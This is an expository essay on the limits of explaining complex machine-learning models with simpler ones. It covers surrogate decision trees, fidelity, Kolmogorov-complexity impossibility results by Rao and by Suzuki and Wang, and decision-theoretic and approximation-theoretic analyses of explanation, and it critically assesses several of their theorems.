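# Can a Simpler Model Explain a More Complex One?

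## What it means for one model to explain another

Interpretability research tries to make machine learning systems understandable to people. A long-running argument in the field is that an explanation must be simpler than the system it explains, so no one can explain a very complex system as a whole. Trained neural networks are the usual example, but the same issue comes up in physics and in any science that replaces a complicated thing with a manageable description.

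"Machine learning could be fundamentally unexplainable", a December 2020 post by George3d6 on the online forum LessWrong, describes a bank whose software sets a limit of $14,200 on a loan to a customer called Steve. A later LessWrong post, *A Parable of Explainability*, retells the story. The software was trained on the records of millions of similar customers, and it draws on terabytes of data about Steve, including his transactions, his browsing history, his taste in music and video of every visit he has made to the bank in twenty years. In the story, the honest answer to why the limit is $14,200 is that 314,667,344,401 parameters (adjustable numbers inside the software) had a significant role in the figure, and that Steve would also have to learn how they relate to nearly 700 billion others. That might take him ten or twenty years, much like training to become a physicist.

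The story uses invented numbers and creates its difficulty by assuming that hundreds of billions of parameters really do matter to this one amount, and that no short explanation, such as a drop in Steve's income, comes close to the truth. Real systems may or may not be like that, and much of the dispute is about whether they are.

### Models, surrogates and fidelity

A *model* is a rule that gives an output for each input. The bank's software is a model that takes in customer records and gives a loan limit. A one-page flow chart that a clerk could use to set loan limits is also a model. Because both are rules of the same general kind, one can be used to explain the other. Analysts who cannot understand the software can build a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that imitates it, and read the surrogate instead.

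*Fidelity* is how closely an explanation's outputs match those of the system it explains, over a stated set of inputs. Accuracy compares outputs with the truth, so a flow chart that reproduced every limit the software sets, including the ones that lose the bank money, would have perfect fidelity but mediocre accuracy. Fidelity also depends on which inputs are used, so a chart that matches the software on salaried customers may match it poorly on the self-employed.

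A *global explanation* is meant to hold for all of a system's inputs and behaviours, while a *local explanation* covers one decision or behaviour. Steve wants a local explanation. According to *A Parable of Explainability*, this should answer why the inputs and their interactions led to this output, and under what conditions the output would have differed. A regulator who wants to know how the software treats every possible applicant is asking for a global explanation, which is a much larger request.

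Most of the systems in this debate are neural networks, which are models made of many small arithmetic steps arranged in layers. The input is a list of numbers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own *weights*, adds up the results and an offset, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A whole layer computes *h* = σ(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is the layer's input, *W* holds the weights, *b* holds the offsets, σ is the nonlinear function, and *h* is the list of *activations* passed to the next layer. Without σ, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. The weights are set by training, in which a program runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. In a language model, the input is a stretch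 of text and the output is a probability for each possible next piece of text. Engineers choose the layout and the training examples but not the individual weights, so a person can have every weight and still not know what any of them contributes.

### Decision trees fitted to networks

Researchers were already building surrogates for neural networks in the 1990s. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presents TREPAN, an algorithm that fits a decision tree to a trained network. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, with each result determining the next test, until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. TREPAN generates inputs, records the network's outputs and grows the tree to reproduce them, without using the network's internal structure. At each step it expands the leaf with the largest share of all inputs that both reach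 it and get different outputs from the tree and the network. Craven and Shavlik limited each tree to fifteen tests to keep it readable. They evaluated the method on four tasks and compared it with C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree from the data without using a network.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN tree accuracy | TREPAN tree fidelity | C4.5 tree accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 71.0% |
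| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 89.2% |

These are respectable figures for trees that fit on a page, but keeping a tree that small makes it match its network less closely. The heart-disease tree's prediction differs from its network's for about one patient in seventeen. Craven and Shavlik accepted that in some domains a tree might have to be very large to match a network closely. Their networks were tiny by later standards, with one hidden layer of at most forty units.

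### Outputs, computation and the world

In the promoter row, the tree gives the right answer 87.6% of the time but the network's answer only 85.7% of the time, so it is a slightly better model of the DNA than of the network. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the tree is for. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* discusses an older distinction between extracting rules *using* a network and extracting them to explain it. In the first case, the network is a means of getting a readable model of the world, so accuracy is what matters, and it is good news that extracted rules sometimes do better than the network on new data. In the second, the rules are supposed to match the network, so every case that they get right and the network gets wrong is an error.

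*ML interpretability* (Räz, 2024) similarly distinguishes understanding *of* a model from understanding *with* a model. Confusing the two can be dangerous. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" was therefore a correct explanation of the model, but it would have been wrong to conclude that asthma itself protects patients. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have withheld from asthmatic patients the aggressive treatment that had lowered their death rate.

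Räz also separates what a model computes from how it computes it. Two programs can return the same sorted list for every input but use quite different procedures. TREPAN works only from inputs and outputs, so its trees explain what the network outputs. Even at 100% fidelity, a question in the tree might not correspond to any step inside the network. This may not matter to Steve, who mainly wants to know which facts would have changed the figure, but it matters a good deal to someone who has to predict how the software will behave on customers unlike any it has processed. Two procedures that agree on every tested input can give different outputs on the next one.

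### Three meanings of "simpler"

The argument about explanation depends on what "simpler" means, and the word has at least three meanings in this literature. A simpler model may have a shorter description, have fewer parts, or be easier for a person to follow. People tend to assume that a model that is simpler in one of these senses is also simpler in the others.

Craven and Shavlik's measurements show that a model with fewer parts can have a longer description. A question in a TREPAN tree can take the form "do at least two of these three conditions hold?", which counts as one part of the tree but takes three conditions to write down. On the promoter task, the TREPAN trees had fewer questions than the C4.5 trees (9.2 against 11.2 on average) but took more symbols to write out (23.8 against 11.2). Craven and Shavlik did not test which kind of tree a biologist would find easier to follow. They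 called comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and used the counts as a proxy. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) surveyed people directly, using multiple-choice questions about what a given formula would output, but most claims that a model is simple are based on counting.

A model's length can be a very poor guide to how easy it is to understand. A nearest-neighbour model stores its whole dataset and answers each new case by copying the answer from the most similar stored case. *Interpretability in ML* points out that such a model may hold billions of points, yet anyone can follow what it does. *Complexity and Explainable AI* (2023), a post on a computational complexity blog, imagines a fast method for solving a large class of problems that look intractable today. Programmers could use it to find the smallest arrangement of logic gates for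 planning a salesman's route, but would have "no clue" why the arrangement worked. The complexity theorist Ryan Williams replied that the same method would also find the shortest proof that the arrangement was correct, though he granted that people might not understand the proof either.

A theorem about the length of descriptions implies a limit on human understanding only if we also assume that length limits what people can follow. The nearest-neighbour model shows that this assumption does not hold in general.

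### Lipton's doubt and the turn to mechanisms

Lipton's 2016 paper helped the field define its terms. It separates *transparency*, which is knowing how a model works, from *post hoc* explanation, which gives useful information about a model's outputs but may not show how the model works. Lipton notes that people explain their own decisions post hoc, even though nobody knows in full how a brain works.

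He then divides transparency by what it applies to. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which is a weighted sum of its inputs, mathematicians can prove that training settles on a single solution, but they had no such guarantee for deep networks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these properties and still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept.

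Simulatability is the property closest to this report's question. Lipton noticed that it can mean either that a person could take in the entire model or only that a person could carry out a single prediction. A balanced decision tree with a million leaves reaches any one answer in about twenty questions, so anybody can follow why it gave that answer, even though nobody can hold the whole tree in mind. A local explanation can therefore be easy when a global one is out of reach, even if every part of the model is open to inspection.

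He concluded that once a model is too large for a person to work through in a "reasonable time", its type stops mattering, though many practitioners resisted this. The phrase is vague, but human capacity is limited enough that the vagueness covers only a few orders of magnitude. A linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Räz replies that a person can still understand the form of a large linear model, because the same change in an input always produces the same change in the output, whatever the starting value. That seems right, and it means that size makes models harder to understand at very different rates, depending on how regular they are.

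Lipton had raised this doubt a year before the paper, in *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), an article for KDnuggets. He asked what happens when a model has a million inputs and the evidence for a prediction is spread across all of them. An explanation that picked out a few prominent inputs would be easy to read but might describe the model badly. He added that people often build complex models to capture patterns they could not have stated concisely, so it would be strange to expect a concise statement afterwards. He hedged these points with "sometimes" and "may". Later writers have been bolder. Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, suggests that explanation may never catch up with the growth of models, although he finds this less troubling than it sounds. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, offers a proof by contradiction: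 a complete set of readable rules for a large language model would amount to an expert system, an older kind of program that runs on explicit rules, and expert systems have always been weaker than language models. But that record covers only the rule sets people have managed to write, so it is weak evidence about what other rule sets could do.

Other researchers explain a trained network by the computations its internal parts carry out, rather than by imitating it from outside. This work is called *mechanistic interpretability*. Golubeva, in *On interpretability in AI*, singles out the "circuits" research that Chris Olah led, first on image classifiers and then on transformers, the design behind most language models. A *circuit* is a small part of a network that, researchers claim, carries out one specific behaviour. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a post optimistic about such work, lists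 some early results: single units that respond to ideas as abstract as Catholicism, and an edit that made a language model's outputs place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The post concedes that in larger models such as GPT-4, the vast majority of weights had no explanation of this kind.

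## Why a shorter description must leave something out

Lipton's doubt about very large models amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. To explain a whole system is to have a model that gives its output on every input.
2. People can use only short models.
3. A very complex system has no short model that matches it exactly.

If all three premises are true, no one can explain the whole of a very complex system. The reasoning is valid, so any dispute must be about the premises. Premise 1 sets a very high standard by requiring perfect fidelity over all inputs. Premise 2 is a claim about people, and Suzuki and Wang (2026) give some figures for it in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*. At 238 words a minute, a person who read day and night would get through about 4 billion bits of English in a year. A language model with seven billion parameters, small by current standards, takes up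 28 billion bits even at only four bits per parameter. The record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000, or about 233,000 bits. These figures rule out reading the weights one by one, but not understanding a long model that follows a simple rule, as nearest-neighbour models do.

The argument has two standard exceptions. The first is the *degenerate case*, a system whose behaviour has a much shorter description than its size suggests, such as a million-row spreadsheet in which each figure in the last column is twice the figure beside it. Premise 3 is false for such a system. The second is a *strong correlate*, a simple quantity that reliably varies with the part of a system's behaviour we care about. If the bank's loan limits nearly always rise and fall with income, a customer who knows his income can predict his limit fairly well without modelling the rest of the software. This relaxes premise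 1, because the customer no longer tries to get every output exactly right.

### Counting the short descriptions

The case for premise 3 begins with counting. Take a system with ten yes/no inputs and one yes/no output. The inputs can occur in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so a table of 1,024 bits, one for the output of each combination, records everything the system does. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables, a number with 309 digits.

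Any language for describing tables has at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁵⁰⁰ = 2⁵⁰¹ − 1 descriptions of 500 bits or fewer, and each description picks out at most one table. Even if every one of them described a different table, they would cover fewer than one table in 2⁵²³. A table filled in by tossing a coin 1,024 times will therefore almost certainly have no description that short. Much smaller savings are rare too, since fewer than one table in 500,000 has a description even 20 bits shorter than the table itself. A cleverer language does not help, because a short description used for one table can't also be used for another.

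Tolerating errors helps, but less than one might hope. Suppose a description is good enough if it gets at most 102 of the 1,024 entries wrong, or about 10%. It then serves for every table that differs from its own in 102 places or fewer, and there are fewer than 2⁴⁷⁹ of those. Covering all 2¹⁰²⁴ tables takes at least 2⁵⁴⁵ descriptions, so most tables still need about 545 bits. The same calculation gives a minimum for other error rates:

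| Wrong entries allowed | Bits that most tables still need (approximate) |
|---|---|
| None | 1,024 |
| 1% | 943 |
| 10% | 545 |
| 20% | 286 |
| 25% | 193 |
| 50% | 1 |

The last row is low because "always yes" or "always no" must be right for at least half of any table.

This argument applies only to tables filled in at random. Trained networks are not produced that way, so it implies nothing about them. A table that isn't random can have a very short description. For example, the one-line rule "yes if at least six inputs are yes" determines all 1,024 entries.

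Tables this small also show that the two exceptions are independent of each other. If the output is yes whenever an odd number of the ten inputs are yes, one sentence describes the table exactly. This is a degenerate case with no strong correlate, since even someone who knows nine of the inputs can only guess the output. The reverse case is a table that copies its first input, except for 102 entries flipped at random. An exact description has to identify the flipped entries, which usually takes more than 470 bits, but the first input is still a strong correlate because it predicts the output nine times in ten.

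### Rao's theorems

Applying this reasoning to systems other than tables requires a measure of length that does not depend on how someone happened to write the system down. The usual choice is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object or computes a given function. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language will run in another once a translator is placed in front of it. That amount can be large, though, since a language could include a one-letter command for a particular neural network, giving that network a very short program. The measure is informative only if one chooses the language before looking at the system.

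Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, builds a theory of explanation on this measure. He treats the system *f* and its explanation *g* as functions from inputs to outputs, with Kolmogorov complexities *K*(*f*) and *K*(*g*). An explanation counts as interpretable if *K*(*g*) is at most a threshold *k*, which represents how much complexity people can cope with. Error is the distance between the outputs of *f* and *g*, measured either as an average over the inputs that occur in practice or as the worst case over all inputs.

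He then defines the *explanation error function*, ε_f(*k*), as the lowest error that any explanation of up to *k* bits can reach, and the *explanation complexity function*, κ_f(δ), as the smallest number of bits with which an explanation can keep the error down to δ. For most random tables with ten inputs, κ_f is about 1,024 bits at zero error and at least about 545 bits at 10% error. The two functions describe the same trade-off, because ε_f(*k*) ≤ δ exactly when *k* ≥ κ_f(δ). A regulator who demands an explanation of at most *k* bits with an error of at most δ is therefore demanding something impossible whenever *k* is below κ_f(δ).

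Rao's central result is that κ_f(0) = *K*(*f*), so a perfect explanation must be at least as complex as the system. Rao also proves, in the Complexity Gap Theorem, that any explanation significantly simpler than the system must differ from it on at least one input. If a program shorter than *K*(*f*) gave the same output as *f* on every input, it would be a program for *f*, which contradicts the definition of *K*(*f*) as the length of the shortest such program.

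Kolmogorov complexity is by definition the length of the shortest exact program, so no shorter program is exact. The equivalence between the two functions also follows from the definitions alone. The theorems make premise 3 precise, but they are not evidence that any actual system has a high *K*(*f*).

The gap in complexity between a system *f* and a simpler explanation *g* sets a minimum on how many errors *g* makes, but that minimum can be a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. If *g* is wrong on some inputs, then *g* plus a list of the exceptions is an exact description of *f*, so the list must make up the difference in length. In the ten-input table, naming an exception takes ten bits, so an explanation 500 bits too short must be wrong on at least about 50 entries. For a system that gives a yes/no verdict on a page of text 10,000 bits long, each exception takes up to 10,000 bits to name.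 An explanation a billion bits simpler than that system need only be wrong on about 100,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible pages. It may be wrong far more often, but the gap in complexity does not prove that it is.

The Burden of Proof's *The Explainability Trilemma*, a blog post on AI assurance, applies the theorem to a model that classifies scans of the retina. A simple explanation could match the model on every scan a clinic would take and differ only on physically impossible combinations of measurements. This is a fair reading of the theorem. The post's further claim that disagreement grows as the explanation gets simpler is less well supported. The lowest achievable error cannot fall as explanations get shorter, but it can stay the same over a long range of lengths.

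The zero-error theorem can fail when error means the average over inputs that occur in practice, although Rao offers a proof for that case. Suppose the tenth input of a random table is always "no" in practice. Half of the entries never come up, so about 512 bits are enough for an average error of zero, while the whole table still has a complexity of about 1,024 bits.

### Random functions and many inputs

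Two of Rao's other theorems go beyond the definitions, and both need correcting. One states that for almost all random tables, every explanation up to nearly the full length of the table is wrong on at least a quarter of the entries. This is false, because a description of the ten-input table can store the first 624 entries and use one more bit to give the more common answer among the other 400. It gets at most 200 entries wrong, which is under 20%, and is only a little over 625 bits long. The mistake is in the last step of the proof, where the number of candidate explanations is far too large for the bound he uses. His method does work for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, or roughly 180 bits here, which is close to the 193 bits that direct counting gives. Random tables are hard to summarise, but the error rises gradually as the description gets shorter.

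The other theorem is about systems with many numerical inputs. Rao considers smooth functions of *d* inputs, each between 0 and 1, whose outputs at any two points differ by at most *L* times the distance between them. One way to describe such a function is to cut the input space into small boxes, by dividing each input's range into equal intervals, and store the output at the centre of each box. The output changes little within a small box, so the stored value is a good approximation throughout. To keep the error below δ, he calculates a description length of the order of (*L*/δ)ᵈ log(*L*/δ) bits, treating *d* as fixed. With ten intervals per input, two inputs require 100 boxes and ten inputs require ten billion.

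Rao concludes from this that the complexity of explaining smooth functions grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but the calculation shows only that this many bits are enough. Many smooth functions have shorter descriptions. The average of a thousand inputs, for example, is smooth and takes a few words to describe. Rao also offers a lower bound meant to show that exponential growth is unavoidable, but when solved for length, the bound grows only in proportion to *d*. It also fails for a constant function, which a single number describes perfectly. The proof assumes that the output always changes at the fastest rate it could.

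A version of the claim does hold. Splitting the range of each of ten inputs in half makes 1,024 boxes. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the function has a small bump or a small dip in each box. An explanation accurate enough to tell bumps from dips has to record all 1,024 tosses, so this is the random table in another form. Every extra input doubles the number of boxes, so the explanation grows exponentially for most functions of this bumpy kind. As with the table, the result does not carry over to a particular function that did not come from coin tosses. Rao points to one way real cases may be easier. If the inputs that occur in practice lie on a ten-dimensional surface within a thousand-dimensional space, the exponent is 10 and not 1,000. He also argues that explanations meant to hold only near one input can be much shorter.

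His paper ends with a "regulatory impossibility" theorem that no framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible explanation error. He is right that if a system's complexity exceeds what people can handle, every explanation they can handle has some worst-case error. He then claims that this error stops being negligible as the gap in complexity widens, but the bound he cites is the smallest possible difference between two outputs, which does not depend on the gap. For a yes/no system, the bound means only that one wrong answer anywhere counts as an error. For a system with finely graded outputs, it may be close to zero. The theorem therefore rules out perfect explanations of very complex systems but leaves open whether good ones exist.

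### Suzuki and Wang's four-way conflict

Rao compares a system with its explanation and leaves aside what the system is for. Suzuki and Wang bring in the task. They argue that four conditions cannot all hold together:

- the system works in an environment where the true relation between inputs and outputs is complex;
- the system performs well;
- people can interpret the explanation of the system;
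- the explanation is completely faithful to the system's behaviour.

Suzuki and Wang's systems may be random, as language models are, so a system gives a probability *Q*(*y* | *x*) to each output *y* for an input *x*. They measure performance by *perplexity*, which is 1/*Q*(*y* | *x*) for the correct output, so lower perplexity means better performance. If a system gives the correct output a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, and the base-2 logarithm of that is 3 bits. If it gives the correct output a probability of 1, its perplexity is 1 and the logarithm is 0. Language researchers often average this measure over the words of a text, but Suzuki and Wang apply it to the whole output.

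In this impossibility proof, a completely faithful explanation is a text from which a fixed program can compute every one of the system's probabilities to any precision. The proof assumes only that an interpretable explanation must be short, without defining interpretability. This is a sensible shortcut because if no faithful explanation is short, none is interpretable either.

To measure the environment, they use the conditional complexity *C*(*y* | *x*), the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output *y* when given the input *x*. Leaving out a constant and a logarithmic term, their inequality is:

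expected log perplexity + expected explanation length ≥ expected *C*(*Y* | *X*)

The averages run over inputs *X* and their correct outputs *Y*, and length is in bits.

The inequality holds because the left-hand side can be read as the length of a message that gives the correct output to someone who already has the input. The message starts with the explanation, from which the receiver can work out the system's probability for every possible output. It then gives a codeword for the correct one. A standard coding method gives likely outputs shorter codewords, so the codeword for *y* has about −log *Q*(*y* | *x*) bits, which is the log perplexity. Together, the explanation and the codeword amount to a program that produces *y* from *x*, so they cannot be shorter than the shortest such program.

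The inequality is correct, but it is a weak constraint on a single output. A program can always produce an output by quoting it, so *C*(*y* | *x*) cannot be much greater than the length of *y*. A yes/no answer has a complexity of about one bit, even if it comes from a random table. A 500-word English answer takes up about 20,000 bits as plain text. If a system always gives the same answer to a given question, then "the output is always the following text", followed by the text, is a completely faithful explanation of its behaviour on that question. This explanation isn't enlightening, but it is short enough to read in about two minutes.

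Suzuki and Wang note that the inequality also covers global explanations, because an explanation of the whole system must be at least as long, up to a constant, as the explanation needed for any one input. That is true, but the minimum is still only about the length of one output. The weights of a small language model are more than a million times longer than a 500-word answer, so the inequality on single outputs does not show that a global explanation has to be anywhere near the size of the weights.

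The inequality becomes much stronger when applied to batches. For the random table, a single large input can contain all 1,024 input combinations, with the list of 1,024 answers as its output. The list has a complexity of about 1,024 bits. A system that gets every answer right with certainty has a log perplexity of zero, so a faithful explanation must be roughly 1,000 bits long. This matches the result of the counting argument. For a system that handles millions of questions, a batch could in principle require an enormously long explanation.

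Whether the inequality requires a long explanation depends on why the outputs are complex. Suppose the correct output for each input is a fresh coin toss. A thousand outputs then have a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but even the best possible system can only give each side a probability of one half, so its log perplexity is also 1,000 bits. These terms cancel, so the inequality allows the short explanation "it tosses a coin". Suzuki and Wang recognise that averages of this kind can hide the effect, and they construct an example where the terms do not cancel because the correct output is always the same long, incompressible string. The explanation must then be about as long as that string, which is again the length of a single output.

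Suppose the true probabilities of the environment, taken together, can be described in *D* bits. We can then transmit a batch of correct outputs by sending that description, followed by codewords based on the true probabilities. No system can have a lower expected log perplexity than the true probabilities do, so the complexity of the batch exceeds any system's log perplexity by at most about *D* bits. The inequality therefore can't require an explanation longer than about *D* bits, however large the batch is. It requires a long explanation only if the environment itself has no short description, which is premise 3 applied to the environment instead of the system.

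Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their conflict would not be a problem if someone found a short program for the true relation between inputs and outputs. They hypothesize that this will not happen, because programs generated text poorly until large language models arrived, but they concede that no numerical calculation could confirm it. Their argument from history is open to the same objection as Cheng's appeal to expert systems. The hypothesis is plausible for language, which draws on a vast number of unrelated facts, but the paper's practical advice depends on it. Suzuki and Wang recommend that designers of explanations give up complete faithfulness and that those who govern AI assume explanations will always be incomplete.

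Their appendix contains a more hopeful result. They first considered measuring the environment's complexity by the length of the shortest program for its whole set of probabilities, and found that this does not work. Suppose we take a simple distribution over outputs and move a tiny amount of probability from a common output to one whose shortest description is a million bits long. Anyone who had a program for the altered distribution could find that output by checking where the two distributions differ, so the program must also be about a million bits long. Yet the original distribution predicts almost as well as the altered one. Nearly all of a system's complexity can therefore lie in details that barely affect its behaviour, and a short model that omits them can still have nearly perfect fidelity.

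### Short programs and human understanding

The main weakness of both papers is that Kolmogorov complexity differs from anything people experience as complexity. For example, it is not the same as file size. Rao estimates the complexity of a neural network from the number of its weights and the precision of each one, which gives an upper bound, since a program can always store the weights as they are. A network with a billion weights, all equal to zero, takes up as much disk space as any other network with a billion weights at the same precision, but it can be described in one line. The size of a trained network therefore doesn't prove premise 3.

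No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a programmer could add a few lines that search through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. The resulting program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. A researcher can show that premise 3 is false of a system by finding a short exact program for it, but a researcher who fails to find one has no general method for proving that none exists.

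A system with low Kolmogorov complexity may still be impossible to understand. Rao equates the measure with "the minimal cognitive resources needed to understand" what a function does, but a few lines of code can generate numbers that look random, and someone who has the code may be unable to predict the next number without running it. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, so the shortest program could take centuries to produce its first output. Suzuki and Wang list running time among the things their analysis leaves out.

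A neural network's training process, for example, is a description of the network it produces. Running the same training script with the same data and starting random numbers produces the same weights, provided the arithmetic is exactly repeatable. For a large language model, this description may not save any space, since the training text usually takes up more room than the weights. But if a network learned a board game by playing against itself, the script generates the data, and the rules of the game fit on a page. The shortest exact description of that network is then at most about as long as the script, however many weights the network has. The network is therefore a degenerate case by the strict definition, and premise 3 is false of it. Even so, reading the whole script does not explain why the network selects one move over another.

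## How much error an explanation can have and still be useful

Rao's theorems rule out perfect short explanations of very complex systems, but few people need a perfect explanation. Someone using an explanation to make a decision needs it to be right about whatever the decision depends on, and can often tolerate errors elsewhere. This relaxes premise 1, which required the correct output on every input.

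Rao's two measures of error can differ widely for the same explanation. *Average error* weights each input by how often it occurs, while *worst-case error* is the largest error on any input, however rare.

A self-driving car might encounter obstacles in ten equally common road conditions and brake in all of them except low sun on a wet road. The explanation "the car brakes for obstacles" has an average error of only 10%, but it misses the one condition in which the car is dangerous. A second explanation might be "the car brakes for obstacles except in fog and in low sun on wet roads", which is wrong only about fog, where the car does brake. A regulator who relied on it would prevent every crash caused by the braking failure, but would also keep the car off foggy roads unnecessarily. Both explanations have a fidelity of 90%, so that figure does not distinguish between them. If low sun on a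 wet road accounted for only one obstacle in a thousand, the average error of the first explanation would drop to 0.1%, but its worst-case error would still be the maximum possible.

### Deciding from an explanation

Yang, Yoder and Zentefis (2025), in *Explaining Models*, work out how much a person loses by basing a decision on an explanation instead of the true model. The person chooses from a finite number of actions, such as allowing self-driving cars in a district or banning them. The payoff depends on the action, the input (the road conditions) and the output (the net benefit of letting the car drive). The true model *f*, which links inputs to outputs, can be any bounded function, but the person understands only a limited family of functions, such as straight lines or polynomials up to some degree.

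An *explainer* is a rule that replaces *f* with a member of this family. Yang and colleagues require it to return *f* unchanged if *f* already belongs to the family, and to be linear, meaning that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. Because many true models share the same explanation, Yang and colleagues judge each action by its payoff under the least favourable of those models.

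The best-known explainer is *least squares*, which picks the member of the family with the smallest average squared distance from the true model. Suppose the only input, *x*, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the net benefit is *x*². The least-squares line is then *x* − 1/6. It is too low by 1/6 at both ends, but the line and the curve have the same mean, 1/3. Least squares preserves the mean whenever the family includes the constant functions, because if the means differed, shifting the line up or down would reduce the squared error.

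Yang and colleagues assume a payoff of the form *w*₀(*a*) + *x*·*w*₁(*a*) + *y*·*w*₂(*a*) for action *a*, input *x* and output *y*, so the average payoff depends on the model only through its mean output. Someone who cares about the average payoff and treats the least-squares explanation as literally true therefore does exactly as well as someone who understands the true model. If allowing the cars subtracts 1/4 from the payoff, both will allow them, because 1/3 is more than 1/4.

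This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the slope of the line doesn't affect the decision and the number 1/3 alone would have been just as good an explanation. The result also requires the person to choose an action before seeing the input. If a driver can switch self-driving on and off as conditions change, at the same cost of 1/4, it is worth having on only when *x* is above 1/2. A driver who trusted the line would switch it on whenever *x* was above 5/12, and would lose out whenever *x* was between 5/12 and 1/2.

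The analyst must also fit the line using the exact distribution of inputs that will occur. Yang and colleagues prove that some distributions arbitrarily close to the true one make the least-squares explanation useless. In the simplest case, the explanation can only be a constant, so the best fit is the mean. Suppose the analyst's sample gives 1% of its weight to one exact set of road conditions that in reality almost never occurs. If any true model's output is lowered by 99,000 at that input and raised by 1,000 everywhere else, the changes cancel out in the sample, because 1% of 99,000 equals 99% of 1,000. The explanation stays the same, although the real mean has risen by 1,000. Reversing the changes would lower the real mean by 1,000, and larger changes could move it by any amount.

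The proof only works if outputs have no upper or lower limit. The explanation brings no improvement there because the worst average payoff is minus infinity with or without it. If we knew that all outputs lay between 0 and 1, the same sampling error could move the mean by at most 0.01. When outputs have sensible limits, small sampling errors therefore do much less damage than the theorem suggests.

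Yang and colleagues prove that no explainer of their kind can help someone who cares only about the worst input, however many coefficients the explanation has. The explanation fixes a finite number of quantities, but there are infinitely many inputs, and at all but a finite number of them the true output could still be anything. With least squares, for example, changing the output at one input out of a continuous range does not change the fitted line. Limits on the outputs do not help, because the output at that input could still be the lowest one allowed. A similar result holds for someone who is unsure how often each input occurs, if the distributions they consider possible vary in more dimensions than the functions they understand.

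These theorems assume that the person knows nothing about the true model apart from the explanation. If an engineer could guarantee that the line was never off by more than 0.2, the worst output would be within 0.2 of the line's lowest point. Yang and colleagues accept that background theory can make explanations useful again. Their example is a treatment whose effect never falls as some demographic variable rises. The worst effect then occurs at the variable's lowest value, so a policymaker only needs to know the effect there.

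The theorem also covers only linear explainers, which excludes some useful ones. A worst-case decision-maker needs only one number for each policy, its lowest net benefit. An explainer that reports this number is not linear, because the lowest value of a sum of two models is not generally the sum of their lowest values. Decision trees like TREPAN's fall outside the theorem for a similar reason. As an alternative, Yang and colleagues propose recommending the best action instead of explaining the model. This requires the designer to know what the person wants, and the researchers note that people often override recommendations in criminal justice, medicine and finance. Whether the system reports the lowest net benefit or recommends an action, someone still has to find the worst output of a very complex model, which may be hard.

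### When a small decision tree is enough

Yang and colleagues fix the family of explanations in advance. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024), Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues instead let the explanation grow and examine how large it has to be. The system being explained is a *concept*, a rule that answers yes or no for every input. The explanation is a decision tree built from a fixed stock of simple yes/no questions, and its size is its *depth*, the largest number of questions it asks about any input. Error is the proportion of inputs on which the tree and the concept disagree, weighted by how often each input occurs.

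They call a concept *approximable* if, for every distribution of inputs and every error rate above zero, some tree has an error rate no higher than that. The concept is also *interpretable* if, for each sufficiently low error rate, there is one tree depth that is enough to reach it on every distribution. Their example is a ball in space, where points inside the ball are "yes" and each question asks which side of a flat surface a point lies on. In two dimensions, the ball is a disc and the surfaces are straight lines.

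If the lines must all be vertical, the disc is not approximable. Each question then depends only on a point's horizontal position, so every tree gives the same answer for the centre of the disc and for a point directly above it, outside the disc. If half of the inputs are at each of these points, every tree is wrong half the time.

If the tree can cut along lines in any direction, the disc is approximable, because enough straight cuts can follow its edge as closely as we like. But it is not interpretable, because the tree needs more cuts as the inputs crowd more tightly around the edge, so no single depth is enough for every distribution of inputs.

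The disc becomes interpretable if inputs never fall in a narrow ring just outside it. When the ring is a tenth as wide as the disc's radius, a regular octagon can surround the disc without leaving the ring, so eight questions, one for each side, can classify every input correctly. When the ring is a hundredth as wide as the radius, the polygon needs 23 sides. The number of questions depends on the width of the ring but not on how the remaining inputs are distributed.

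Bressan and colleagues prove that every concept falls into one of these three cases, and that an interpretable concept needs only a tree of fixed depth, whatever the distribution and however low the error rate. This holds if the stock of questions has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of points that the questions can split into yes and no in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, it is three. No concept then needs trees that get slowly deeper as the error rate falls. If the VC dimension is infinite, the depth grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of one over the error rate, and they do not know whether it has to grow at all.

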